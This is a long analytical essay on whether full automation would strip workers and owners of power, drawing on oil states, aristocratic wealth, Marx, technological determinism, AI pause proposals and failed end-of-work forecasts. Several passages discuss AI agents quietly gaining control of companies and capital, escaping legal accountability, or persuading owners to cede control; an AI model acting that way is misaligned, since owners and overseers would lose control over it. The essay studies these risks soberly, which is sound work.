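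Foreign buyers have rarely used their leverage to help an oil state's citizens, but workers and soldiers have sometimes brought down its government. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike against the Shah, and output fell from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The workers were a tiny part of the population but had great workplace power. Smith and Waldner quote the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who explained that the Shah, relying on oil, had not ruled in alliance with "any independent social class". This left him without allies when the revolution came. He left Iran in January 1979, and his last government fell in February, when the army declared itself neutral.

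Oil revenue can buy weapons, but it is harder to use it to secure obedience. Ross found that oil exporters had larger military budgets but not larger armies. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and that even a dictator has to avoid angering the part of the population that soldiers and police come from. An AI-run force might remove this limit, provided the ruler could control it. After full automation, a government might therefore need its people even less than oil states do.

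They may also make the outlook for democracies seem too bleak. Most of the oil states in these studies were dictatorships before they became rich, and the evidence that oil keeps dictators in power is much stronger than the evidence that it destroys democracies. If income from AI works like income from oil, it would probably help the Chinese Communist Party more than endanger elections in the United States. But every democracy that has survived an oil boom still needed most of its people to work.

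## Whether owners of capital keep their power

A government that no longer needed most people's work might still need the owners of the machines it relied on. Class analysts generally expect those owners to gain from automation, since they keep what they used to pay in wages. Some writers on AI expect the owners to lose along with workers, because AI could take over investing and managing as well as labor.

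### Why the rich could pull further ahead

Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that owners of capital gain. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own, and live on wages. If all income came from property, and all property earned the same return, the Gini for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

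Trammell and Patel expect a worse result because some kinds of property would gain much more value than others. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house in Kansas City is of no use for automated production. Company shares should do better, but the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of household-owned public stock, while the bottom half own 1 percent. The Gini coefficient for public stock is probably well over 0.9. Stakes in private AI startups are even more concentrated.

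Even such extreme inequality could be stable if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. In practice the rich tend to save a larger share. Suppose two equally rich families live entirely on investments that return 10 percent a year. One reinvests 80 percent of its income and the other 40 percent, so their fortunes grow by 8 and 4 percent a year. After 50 years the first family is more than six times as rich as the second. Today falling returns on capital limit such gaps, but Trammell and Patel expect this limit to disappear under full automation.

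The rich can also earn higher returns. They can pay for expert advice and buy into private companies, which outsiders find hard to value. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent recently. AI might help small investors by valuing these firms or pooling their savings, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap in returns would close entirely.

Old fortunes would also become harder to overtake. New entrepreneurs now displace some heirs, but heirs could own AI entrepreneurs. A family that squandered its money could not earn it back by working, so parents would have more reason to lock their wealth in trusts. In the long run, nearly everything would belong to the families that started richest, saved most and took the right amount of risk. Most present owners would therefore hold a shrinking share of wealth as a few others gained, and someone with a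 modest pension fund might have more in common with workers than with the founder of an AI company.

### How owners could lose their share

The opposing case also starts from the difficulty of buying into the best investments, but it concludes that AIs would benefit instead of rich people. It relies on a comparison with Europe's landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, and lost its dominance over the next 100 to 200 years. The argument has four parts:

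1. The form of capital changes. Factories and railroads earned more than farmland, and some of the people who built them had started with little money. AI may create new kinds of capital that today's owners don't hold.
2. Nobody can own a share of everything. A stock-market fund mostly holds established companies, while much of the growth goes to new ones. Some of these grow out of their own profits and never need outside investors.
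3. Value leaks to people who know more than the owner. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could take nearly all the surplus as rent. The same landlord could not tell how much a site was worth to a factory owner. Human investors would be at a similar disadvantage with AI agents.
4. Managers have more control over a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would be faster and better informed than human ones.

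Human owners could gradually lose most of their share of wealth even if AI agents kept only a small part of each gain. Suppose the economy keeps doubling in size. Each time, existing owners capture 90 percent of the new wealth, and AI agents keep the other 10 percent and become owners themselves. The human share shrinks by a twentieth with each doubling and falls below half after 14, when people would be about 8,000 times as rich as at the start. This is the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, applied to owners.

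The calculation assumes that the newcomers are AIs that own their wealth, and that none of it returns to people through taxes or trade. If people owned the AIs, they would also own the AIs' 10 percent. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit nevertheless called the argument convincing and expected the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero.

### What happened to the nobility

Some readers objected to the comparison because the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that people notice the families that survived and forget those that lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform. The answer also depends on who counts as noble. England and Scotland together had only 322 peers in 1707, while nobles made up about 2 percent of Europe's population in the eighteenth century.

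The best records cover the British peers. In *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton (2022) used probate records, which give the value of a person's estate at death. They found that hereditary peers did not grow poorer during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century, and that their wealth fell seriously only with the Second World War. In an article for The Conversation, they wrote that peers' average wealth fell from over £20 million in the early twentieth century, in today's money, to about £5 million later. Since the 1980s, peers' estates have recovered to Victorian levels after inflation, but not relative to the country's wealth.

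These averages understate the decline of the older families, because governments gave new peerages to businessmen who were much richer than the landed peers, which kept the average up between the wars. But the records leave out trusts and much family land, so peers were probably richer than the averages suggest.

*A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018* (Bond and Morton, 2023) examines possible causes of the decline in peers' wealth. Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value around the end of the nineteenth century while peers' estates held up, which suggests that many peers had already moved money into other investments. The decline began with those who inherited their titles after the First World War. The top rate of inheritance tax doubled to 40 percent in 1920 and later reached 80 percent. Other rich people also lost ground, with the richest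 1 percent's share of Britain's wealth falling from about 70 percent at the end of the nineteenth century to less than 20 percent in the early 1980s. Even so, the median peer was a millionaire, in 2018 money, throughout the period.

The nobility of Paris also gained from early industrialization. Piketty, Rosenthal and Postel-Vinay, in *Wealth Concentration in a Developing Economy*, found that aristocrats' share of the largest estates rose until 1857, then fell as industrial and financial fortunes grew. But passive owners as a group did not lose their position. Just before the First World War, the richest Parisians were mostly retired people in their seventies and eighties who lived on their investments. Piketty and colleagues attribute the later fall in top fortunes to war, inflation and the Great Depression, and think progressive taxes probably stopped the rich from rebuilding them.

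Sweden fits the comparison better. *Aristocratic Wealth and Inequality in a Changing Society* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2019) examined the estates of more than 200 nobles for each of four years between 1750 and 1900. The nobles' share of all private wealth fell from 29 to 5 percent, before Sweden had universal suffrage or high inheritance taxes. A few nobles still had the country's largest fortunes in 1900, but a large minority were no richer than the average Swede.

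The studies support the claim that a new economy can dilute an old elite's share. They give less support to the claim that owners can't adapt, because many British peers did adapt, and politics and war caused much of the old elites' losses in Britain and France. They also show that wealth does not guarantee political power. In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget that taxed land and high incomes, and in 1911 Parliament took away its power to block such budgets. Peers kept much of their money for decades afterward, but they could not stop later governments from taxing it.

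The comparison is weakest in its account of the newcomers. Industrialization gave power to industrialists, who as people could own factories, go to court and sit in Parliament, and not to the steam engines themselves.

### Whether AI would be property or a rival

Trammell and Patel treat AI as the steam engine in this story, because people still own it even though it may invest, invent products and run companies. Those who expect owners to lose their power treat AI as the industrialist.

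Current law supports Trammell and Patel's view, because an AI cannot own property in its own name. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks this arrangement would be hard to maintain. Without property rights, AIs would find it difficult to trade and make contracts, so people would have practical reasons to grant them these rights. Some writers also propose such rights to give AIs a stake in the legal system. But if AIs could own capital and invested better than people, they would end up with most of it even if they respected everyone else's property.

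An AI could also gain control without owning anything. A person might hold all the shares in a company whose AI managers made every decision, and might be unable to judge whether those decisions were good. The owner could dismiss the managers, but only by handing the company to another AI that was equally hard to judge. The owner might keep receiving dividends but would have little power over the company.

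How likely owners are to lose power to AI depends partly on what companies want to build. People who expect owners to lose power concede that companies have little direct economic reason to create AIs with long-term goals of their own, because obedient ones are more useful. They therefore see regulation as a promising remedy and suggest requiring human approval of important decisions. Critics are less hopeful because an employee who can pursue a distant goal for years is worth more than one who needs new instructions every hour, and the same is probably true of AI. But an AI can pursue its owner's goal for years without having a different goal of its own, so the critics' point shows only that AI agents will become more independent, not that they will become disloyal.

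A related reply is that well-aligned AI would keep owners in control. Suppose the aristocracy had owned 60 percent of the capital in 1800, and 60 percent of all industrialists and workers had then devoted themselves to enriching aristocrats. The aristocracy would probably have kept about 60 percent of the capital. An AI that faithfully served its owner would be like those industrialists. It would use its superior knowledge for its owner in every deal, so the owner would not lose value to others.

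This answers much of the argument about leakage, but it assumes that aligned AI is as productive as unaligned AI. If loyalty made AI slower or more expensive, owners who insisted on it would lose ground to those who did not, as Mowshowitz expects. It also assumes that the AI serves its owner rather than the company that built it. Owners' wishes might also change. Kulveit objects that economists usually treat people's preferences as fixed, although culture shapes them and AI may come to shape culture. A very persuasive AI adviser might lead an owner to give up control willingly.

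Alignment would also not protect small owners from large ones. If every AI loyally served its owner, the people with the most AI would have the best advice, lobbyists and security. That outcome fits Trammell and Patel's forecast and the older class analysis better than it fits the claim that all humans lose power.

### Who would enforce ownership

Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but thinks they leave the most doubtful premises unstated. Those premises are that people remain the main holders of capital and can make sensible decisions about it, and that property rights survive indefinitely, even for people who own whole galaxies. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who compares such ownership claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology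 analyst Ben Thompson objects more mildly, finding it odd that AI could become so capable and yet remain under human control and the property law of 2025.

Owners can lose their property to other people even without AI. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the police arrested him in 2003. The government sent his oil company, Yukos, enormous tax bills, then auctioned off its main production unit, which a state company soon owned. Khodorkovsky had money, lawyers and legal title, but the government controlled the courts and police.

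Most governments treat large owners better than this, partly because, as Block argued, they need private investment. A government with its own AI to build factories and power plants would need that investment less. Owners could then lose their leverage for much the same reason as workers, even if every AI obeyed its instructions.

Democratic governments might still protect property, and Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation. They argue that "real power" can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that a society could deliberately keep some of this power in many hands. They compare this effort to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit. Kulveit replied that biological weapons, one of the dangers they mention, mostly threaten people, so a state that ran on machines would have less to fear from them. A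 government that did fear its citizens would have a reason to confine them or reduce their number. This reply is persuasive about biological weapons, though people might find other ways to disrupt machines.

Owners also face a choice between avoiding the state and relying on it. Trammell and Patel expect automation to make capital more mobile, and suggest that some of it could move to international waters or outer space, where no government would tax it. But no government's police would protect it there, so the owners would need their own armed force, and their security would depend on whether that force's machines obeyed them.

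### Marx's capitalist

Marx's account leaves room for owners who are rich but not in command. In *Capital*, he describes the capitalist as "capital personified", a person who does what competition requires. The owner has nearly absolute authority over workers inside the factory, but competition forces the owner to cut costs and reinvest, whether or not the owner is greedy. In the preface, Marx says he does not hold individuals responsible for economic relations they did not create.

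One of his examples is an 1863 petition from 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood's. The firms deplored the long hours that children worked in their potteries. They said competition from other manufacturers prevented them from shortening the hours by agreement among themselves, and they asked for a law.

Competition also ruins many of the capitalists who try to keep up with it. Marx wrote that "one capitalist always kills many", as large firms take over small ones. He therefore expected most owners to lose their property, much as Trammell and Patel do. He also expected the workers employed by the remaining capitalists to end this process with a revolution, but under full automation there might be no such workers.

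In the third volume of *Capital*, which Engels published in 1894, Marx described owners who had no work left to do. He compared managers to an orchestra conductor, who need not own the instruments. In companies with many shareholders, hired managers ran the business and the owners only collected a return. Marx concluded that the capitalist was becoming unnecessary to production. He saw this as a step toward ownership by the people who did the work, since the managers were employees themselves. If the managers were AIs, the same step could leave no human in control of production.

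Marx's account explains why owners might delegate more to AI than they would like, but it does not show that delegating would lose them their wealth. Shareholders have let managers run their companies for well over a century and have mostly kept their dividends, because courts made managers answer to shareholders. Owners would lose as a class only if AI managers escaped that kind of legal control or governments stopped enforcing it.

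In 1864 Parliament gave the pottery owners the law they had asked for by bringing the potteries under the Factory Acts, so no firm had to limit children's hours alone. Owners who wanted people to keep the final say over AI could ask for a similar rule, but it would have to bind their foreign competitors too.

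## Histories of technology and the question of inevitability

A rule that binds every competitor can help only if people are able to decide which machines they build and how they use them. Critics accuse both Marxists and AI writers of denying this. They call it technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The charge mixes three claims, and a person can hold any one of them without the others:

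1. Technology follows a fixed path. People everywhere make roughly the same inventions in roughly the same order, whatever they want.
2. Technology fixes social relations, such as who owns the tools and who takes orders.
3. Competition selects the winning technology. People can refuse it, but those who refuse lose out to those who adopt it.

Workers can do little except prepare if the path of technology is fixed, but if competition drives it, they might change the outcome by changing the terms on which firms and countries compete.

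### Marx's mills

Marx seemed to say that technology fixes social relations when he wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist". Heilbroner opened a well-known 1967 discussion of determinism, *Do Machines Make History?*, with this line. The line is poor history, because feudal lords already had power and favored the mill that added to it. MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, cites the historian Marc Bloch, who found that lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they could collect more dues from peasants who used a central watermill.

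Marx put the idea more carefully in an 1859 preface. Relations of production, meaning who owns and controls what, suit a given stage in the growth of the productive forces. Eventually they hold those forces back, and a period of revolution begins. G. A. Cohen defended this theory in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), arguing that productive forces tend to grow because people face scarcity and are intelligent enough to adopt better methods. He also argued that an economic structure exists because it gives those forces the most room to grow, much as birds have hollow bones because they help them fly. Serfdom, for example, suited steam-powered factories badly because it tied people to the land.

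Cohen's productive forces include people's skill and knowledge as well as machines, so his theory is not strictly about technology. It leaves open how a better structure replaces a worse one. Andrew Levine and Erik Olin Wright objected in 1980 that a class may have a strong interest in changing society but lack the capacity to do it. Their objection is more serious under full automation because workers could no longer stop production. Taken literally, Cohen's rule would then favor whatever arrangement let the machines produce the most, even if it left people out. This is close to the AI disempowerment claim. But Cohen expected production to grow because people wanted to escape scarcity and toil, and that reason would no longer apply if people no longer made the decisions.

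MacKenzie thinks that *Capital* contains a very different theory, in which social relations shape machines. Marx's history of the machine begins with impoverished craftsmen becoming employees of a merchant, who now owned the looms they had already been using. Employers then gathered workers under one roof and divided up the work, until a wire might pass through ninety-two pairs of hands before it became a needle. On this reading, industrial capitalists came before the steam-mill, and they had a reason to want machines because skilled workers could still resist.

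### Machines that could have been different

MacKenzie tests whether social relations affect the design of a machine by looking for cases where engineers could have built something else and asking why they didn't. Noble's machine tools are one example, and Cynthia Cockburn's history of British printing provides another. In the late nineteenth century, newspaper owners wanted a machine to replace the well-paid men who set type by hand. The Hattersley typesetter split the job into parts, some of which employers could give to lower-paid workers, while the Linotype kept the job whole. The London printers' union preferred the Linotype because it did not depend on "boy or girl labour", and the Linotype became the standard machine. The union also campaigned to keep women out of the trade, so male printers protected their position partly at women's expense.

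Their success lasted for decades but eventually ended. In 1986 Rupert Murdoch dismissed about 5,500 striking newspaper workers in London and moved his papers to a new plant, where computers had made the typesetters' craft unnecessary.

Employers don't always choose the most efficient machine. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic molding machines at his farm-equipment factory in Chicago. According to Robert Ozanne's history of the company, as MacKenzie reports it, the machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the skilled molders had. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, but by then they had destroyed the molders' union, so the investment may still have been worthwhile for the bargaining power it gave him.

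A 2025 philosophy article applies this side of Marx to large language models. On its reading of Marx, investment tends to flow to inventions that weaken workers' bargaining power, so workers with more power could get different inventions. They would need a say in what technologies companies finance and how those companies design them. Workers at the British arms manufacturer Lucas Aerospace tried to get such a say in the 1970s. Threatened with layoffs, they drew up plans to make socially useful products instead of weapons and to use their skills more fully. Managers rejected the plans, and the workers had no control over investment.

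### Competition without inevitability

These cases show that people can shape a technology in a particular workplace for years or even decades, but not that a whole society can refuse a technology that makes its rivals much stronger. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that people can have this local influence even though competition limits what whole societies can choose. Inside one factory, the outcome may depend on a union or a manager's prejudices. Over longer periods and across many countries, economic and military competition favors some choices over others, and societies that choose badly copy their rivals, fall behind or lose their independence. This can happen even if no particular invention is inevitable and nobody wants the result.

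Much depends on how large the advantage is and whether it keeps growing. If one country uses AI to become 10 percent richer and its neighbor chooses not to use it, the neighbor stays about 10 percent behind. But in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, full automation lets an economy grow by 18 percent a year. If the first country grew at that rate and its neighbor grew by 2 percent a year from the same starting point, the first economy would be more than four times as large after ten years.

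A state can sometimes survive even a gap that size. North Korea has survived, although South Korea's economy is dozens of times larger. But it has done so by building nuclear weapons, which supports Dafoe's emphasis on military competition, and its survival has done little for its people's freedom.

Japan is a good test because guns arrived there at a known date, 1543. *Guns and Government* (2009) compares it with Europe, where guns developed over several centuries, and concludes that stronger government, not guns, was the main force behind the military revolutions in both. Guns therefore did not determine social relations by themselves. After Japan's civil wars ended in the early seventeenth century, its rulers restricted gunmaking and production fell, though many villagers kept guns to protect their crops. The rulers could restrain the technology because for more than two centuries they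 had no serious rival at home and little fear of invasion. Military competition returned when American warships arrived in 1853, and within about twenty years Japan had a conscript army with modern rifles.

The competition premise in *Gradual Disempowerment* is best understood in the same way. It requires that firms and countries gain a great deal by replacing people, that their rivals cannot survive without doing the same, and that competitors cannot enforce an agreement to hold back. These conditions could hold without AI following a fixed path. Davidson doubts that the second condition holds for the few companies and countries that lead in AI, since they have some room to cooperate. The premise is stronger for a small firm with many competitors, which can seldom afford to keep expensive workers out of principle.

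### "The future of AI is already written"

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argued in a 2025 essay that physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilization. Companies can build tools that help workers or agents that replace them, but Mechanize holds that somebody will build the agents because they will be more useful. In its view, the only choice left is whether to hurry. Drago, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, quotes the essay at length in *Technocalvinism* and answers it point by point.

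Mechanize's main evidence is that people often make the same discovery independently. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, monarchs and professional armies. Mechanize estimates that enough computing power to train a model as good as GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later.

Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals, but Drago points out that people can push carts. The Romans made a durable concrete that later builders could not reproduce for nearly two thousand years. These examples disprove the idea that technology follows a strictly fixed path. They are weaker evidence that people can safely refuse a powerful technology, since Spanish steel, guns and horses, along with smallpox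 and the Spaniards' many local allies, helped end the Aztec empire.

Mechanize allows that people can restrain a technology when a substitute works about as well. It argues that they could limit nuclear energy because they had coal and gas, but nothing else did what nuclear weapons do, so many countries built them. But the weapons spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. Treaties, inspections and American promises to defend allies kept the number down. They did not lead the strongest powers to disarm, which would be more comparable to the United States and China giving up full automation.

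Drago also argues that people can create substitute technologies. Governments subsidized wind and solar power long before either was competitive, and both can now often match fossil fuels on price. Companies might likewise develop AI that makes workers productive enough to compete with AI that replaces them. Drago expects a large market for such tools while people still have wages to spend, because they will pay to stay employed. The main doubt is whether human help will remain useful. For some years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but today's chess programs gain little from human advice.

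Drago accuses Mechanize of inconsistency, arguing that it would not need to recruit talented engineers for something that will happen anyway. This is not quite fair, because Mechanize admits that people can affect the timing. But even if automation is inevitable, its timing matters a lot to workers, because slower automation gives them more years to bargain for lasting protection.

Inevitability also does not make the outcome good. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described "technodeterminist", points out that Mechanize offers almost no evidence for its prediction of a very good life after automation. Kulveit, whose own work critics call deterministic, rejects Mechanize's essay because it leaves out human agency. He admits that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but thinks a civilization able to act deliberately could choose among technologies.

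### Six weeks in 2026

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

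The decision shows that competition does not determine everything a company does. But one company's pause does not stop its rivals, or even all of its own research.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new leading model to do AI research. Anthropic has committed to 14 days, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waits of 60 and 14 days in a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model,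 which is only slightly worse. These estimates don't establish what a longer or more general pause would do.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. They therefore think that predicting when capabilities will arrive is the wrong focus. The history of electricity supports their argument. The economist Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, seventeen years after Edison opened his first power stations. Their share reached about half only around 1920, partly because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit.

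Organizations that change slowly would give workers valuable time, but they would not keep workers necessary. New companies that used AI from the start would have no old habits to change, and if they were much cheaper to run, they could replace the slow ones, consistent with the competition premise.

### Who could change course

Marxists who follow MacKenzie's reading expect workers to redirect technology through unions, strikes and control of investment. Those closer to Cohen expect a revolution once capitalism holds back production. Both outcomes depend on a working class strong enough to act, so if AI removes workers' leverage, either would have to happen before then.

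AI writers more often address governments and the people who run AI companies. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more hope in reforming institutions so that society can absorb the changes.

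Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* applies to AI the political theorist Langdon Winner's warning that choices about a technology become harder to change once people have invested in it. Companies were expected to spend about $700 billion on AI equipment and buildings in 2026. Winner's example was a tomato harvester developed at the University of California, which only large growers could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. The university, a public institution, could have developed something else, but by 1973 most of the small growers who might have wanted it were gone.

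Drago appeals to AI researchers, who are so scarce that Meta reportedly offered one of them more than a billion dollars. In Silver's terms, they have enormous marketplace power, and they have used such power before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Palantir later took over much of the work. To stop a technology rather than one employer's part in it, researchers at rival companies would have to refuse together before AI could do their research for them.

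## The record of predictions about falling wages and the end of work

Advice to act before workers lose their leverage depends on a forecast, and forecasts about machines and work have a poor record. Since the 1840s, writers have predicted that machines would make workers poorer or put them out of work. Predictions of mass joblessness have failed so far. Predictions about how workers and owners would share the gains have been more accurate in some periods than in others.

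### Poorer, or only further behind

Immiseration is the Marxist term for the idea that capitalism impoverishes workers. In the absolute version, workers can buy less than before. In the relative version, they may live better but fall further behind the owners. Marx wrote passages that support each version, but he gave no dates for what he predicted. The *Communist Manifesto* describes workers sinking into pauperism as industry advances. In lectures in 1847, Marx compared the worker to someone whose small house seems adequate until a neighbor builds a palace. In *Capital*, he wrote that workers' situation gets worse as capital grows, whether their pay is high or low.

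Engels described the poverty of English workers in an 1845 book, and the economic historian Robert Allen named a period of slow wage growth after him. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) calculates that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

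| Period | Growth in output per worker, per year | Growth in real wages, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Workers' share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, then returned to its old level by about 1900. Relative immiseration was therefore real for two or three generations, but it was ending when Marx and Engels wrote about it. These averages show no absolute immiseration, though some trades, such as handloom weaving, were ruined.

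Allen argues that the new inventions increased the demand for capital, and the rate of profit rose from about 10 percent to over 20 percent. Owners saved and invested much of this profit. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the inventions, wages began to rise along with output. On this account, the pause ended without help from unions or Parliament. Allen mentions other explanations, including the tariffs that kept food expensive until 1846 and the cheap American grain that arrived after 1870, but thinks they may have been incidental.

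Others dispute that there was much of a pause. Allen reports that the economic historian Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster than output, but finds Clark's figures unconvincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees with Allen that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy with their pay. But wages roughly kept up when measured against the prices of the goods workers produced, so labor's share changed little. The two measures can differ if food prices rise faster than cloth prices, because a weaver who earns the same share of the cloth's price then can't buy as much bread. Crafts concludes that anyone who wants a historical example of technology badly reducing labor's share "must look elsewhere".

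Even if Allen is right, the end of the pause is only partly reassuring. More investment raised wages because the new machines still needed people.

Some later Marxists moved the prediction of absolute immiseration from Europe to poor countries, where it has also failed, at least on average. The share of the world's population in extreme poverty fell from around 40 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent today, largely because of growth in China and the rest of Asia.

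### The labor share since 1950

For much of the twentieth century, economists thought labor's share of income hardly changed. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* quotes Keynes, who in 1939 called this stability "a bit of a miracle." Robert Solow suspected it might be an optical illusion.

American workers received about 65 percent of nonfarm business output in the early 1950s, according to Hiring Lab (2026), Indeed's research arm. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts the share at 63.9 percent in early 2000 and 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. The index of this share in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell by another 0.7 percent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure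 and reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half of the country's income. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of around 60 percent for the past century is therefore out of date for American business.

Generative AI cannot explain most of this. The official index implies that the share had already fallen to about 56 percent by 2017, roughly two thirds of the decline since 2000. Karabarbounis and Neiman, in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, found that labor's share had fallen in most countries since the early 1980s, and attributed about half of the fall to cheaper machines and computers. But that explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one, and most estimates are lower. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis 2024) also considers changes in competition between firms and in the labor and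 capital markets.

American workers have experienced relative but not absolute immiseration since 2000. The typical full-time worker's weekly pay, after inflation, was a little under 10 percent higher in 2019 than in 1979, while output per hour roughly doubled.

### Five forecasts of the end of work

In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people in advanced countries would be four to eight times better off and might work only fifteen hours a week. He expected "technological unemployment" to be temporary. Incomes in Britain and the United States have already reached his range, but working hours have fallen far less than he predicted. Hiring Lab puts the average week in American private companies at around 34 hours, four years before Keynes's deadline. People took most of the gains as goods instead of free time. How much free time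 they took also depended on law and bargaining, which may help to explain why the average German works about 1,340 hours a year and the average American about 1,800.

In March 1964, American academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and Robert Heilbroner, who later wrote *Do Machines Make History?* They argued that computers and automatic machines would need less and less human labor, so jobs could no longer be the main way to distribute income, and they asked for a guaranteed income for everyone. They gave no exact date but thought the change had begun. A government commission concluded in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Unemployment fell from about 5 percent in 1964 to 3.5 percent in 1969, helped by tax cuts and Vietnam War spending.

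The economist Wassily Leontief wrote in 1983 that people would lose their importance in production as horses had when farmers bought tractors. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. He gave no date for the change, but in a 1986 book he and Faye Duchin estimated that by 2000 automation could let the United States produce the same goods with about 20 million fewer workers than 1980 methods would require. The number of Americans with jobs rose from 101 million in 1983 to 137 million in 2000, rather than falling as the number of horses had. Their estimate of the labor saved could still have been roughly right, because the economy also produced much more.

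In *The End of Work* (1995), the writer Jeremy Rifkin warned that machines could replace more than 90 million of the United States' 124 million workers. Five years later, unemployment there was at its lowest in three decades. Rifkin was right that factories would employ fewer people. American manufacturing lost over four million jobs between 1995 and 2019, partly to imports, but services added far more. His boldest prediction was that mass employment in business would disappear from rich countries in less than a century, and that deadline is still decades away.

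The best-known recent estimate is Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's from 2013, that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within "a decade or two". They had experts judge whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model on those judgments and used it to estimate the risk for 702 occupations from the dexterity, creativity and social skill each required. They were estimating what would be technically possible, but many readers mistook the figure for a prediction of how many jobs would disappear.

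Later researchers questioned even the technical estimate. Frey and Osborne had rated whole occupations, but people with the same job title do different things. They gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent chance of automation, yet a 2016 study by Melanie Arntz and colleagues reported that only about a quarter of these clerks worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Arntz and her colleagues looked at individual workers' tasks and estimated that only 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk. A 2018 study for the OECD put the share at 10 percent. OECD researchers later found that between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by about 6 percent in high-risk occupations and 18 percent in low-risk ones. The ratings were somewhat useful for predicting which jobs would grow slowly, but not for predicting mass unemployment.

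Frey and Osborne's estimates have been less useful for generative AI. They ranked software developers and graphic designers among the workers safest from automation, with risks of about 4 and 8 percent. Both occupations are now among the first that economists examine for AI's effects.

### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

Total employment figures may not show what happens to the people whose jobs disappear. In the early twentieth century, connecting telephone calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. AT&T introduced dial service in over half of the country's exchanges between 1920 and 1940, city by city, so researchers can compare cities before and after the change. An early draft of *Automation and the Plight of Young Workers* found that the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent, a loss equal to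 about 2 percent of young women's jobs.

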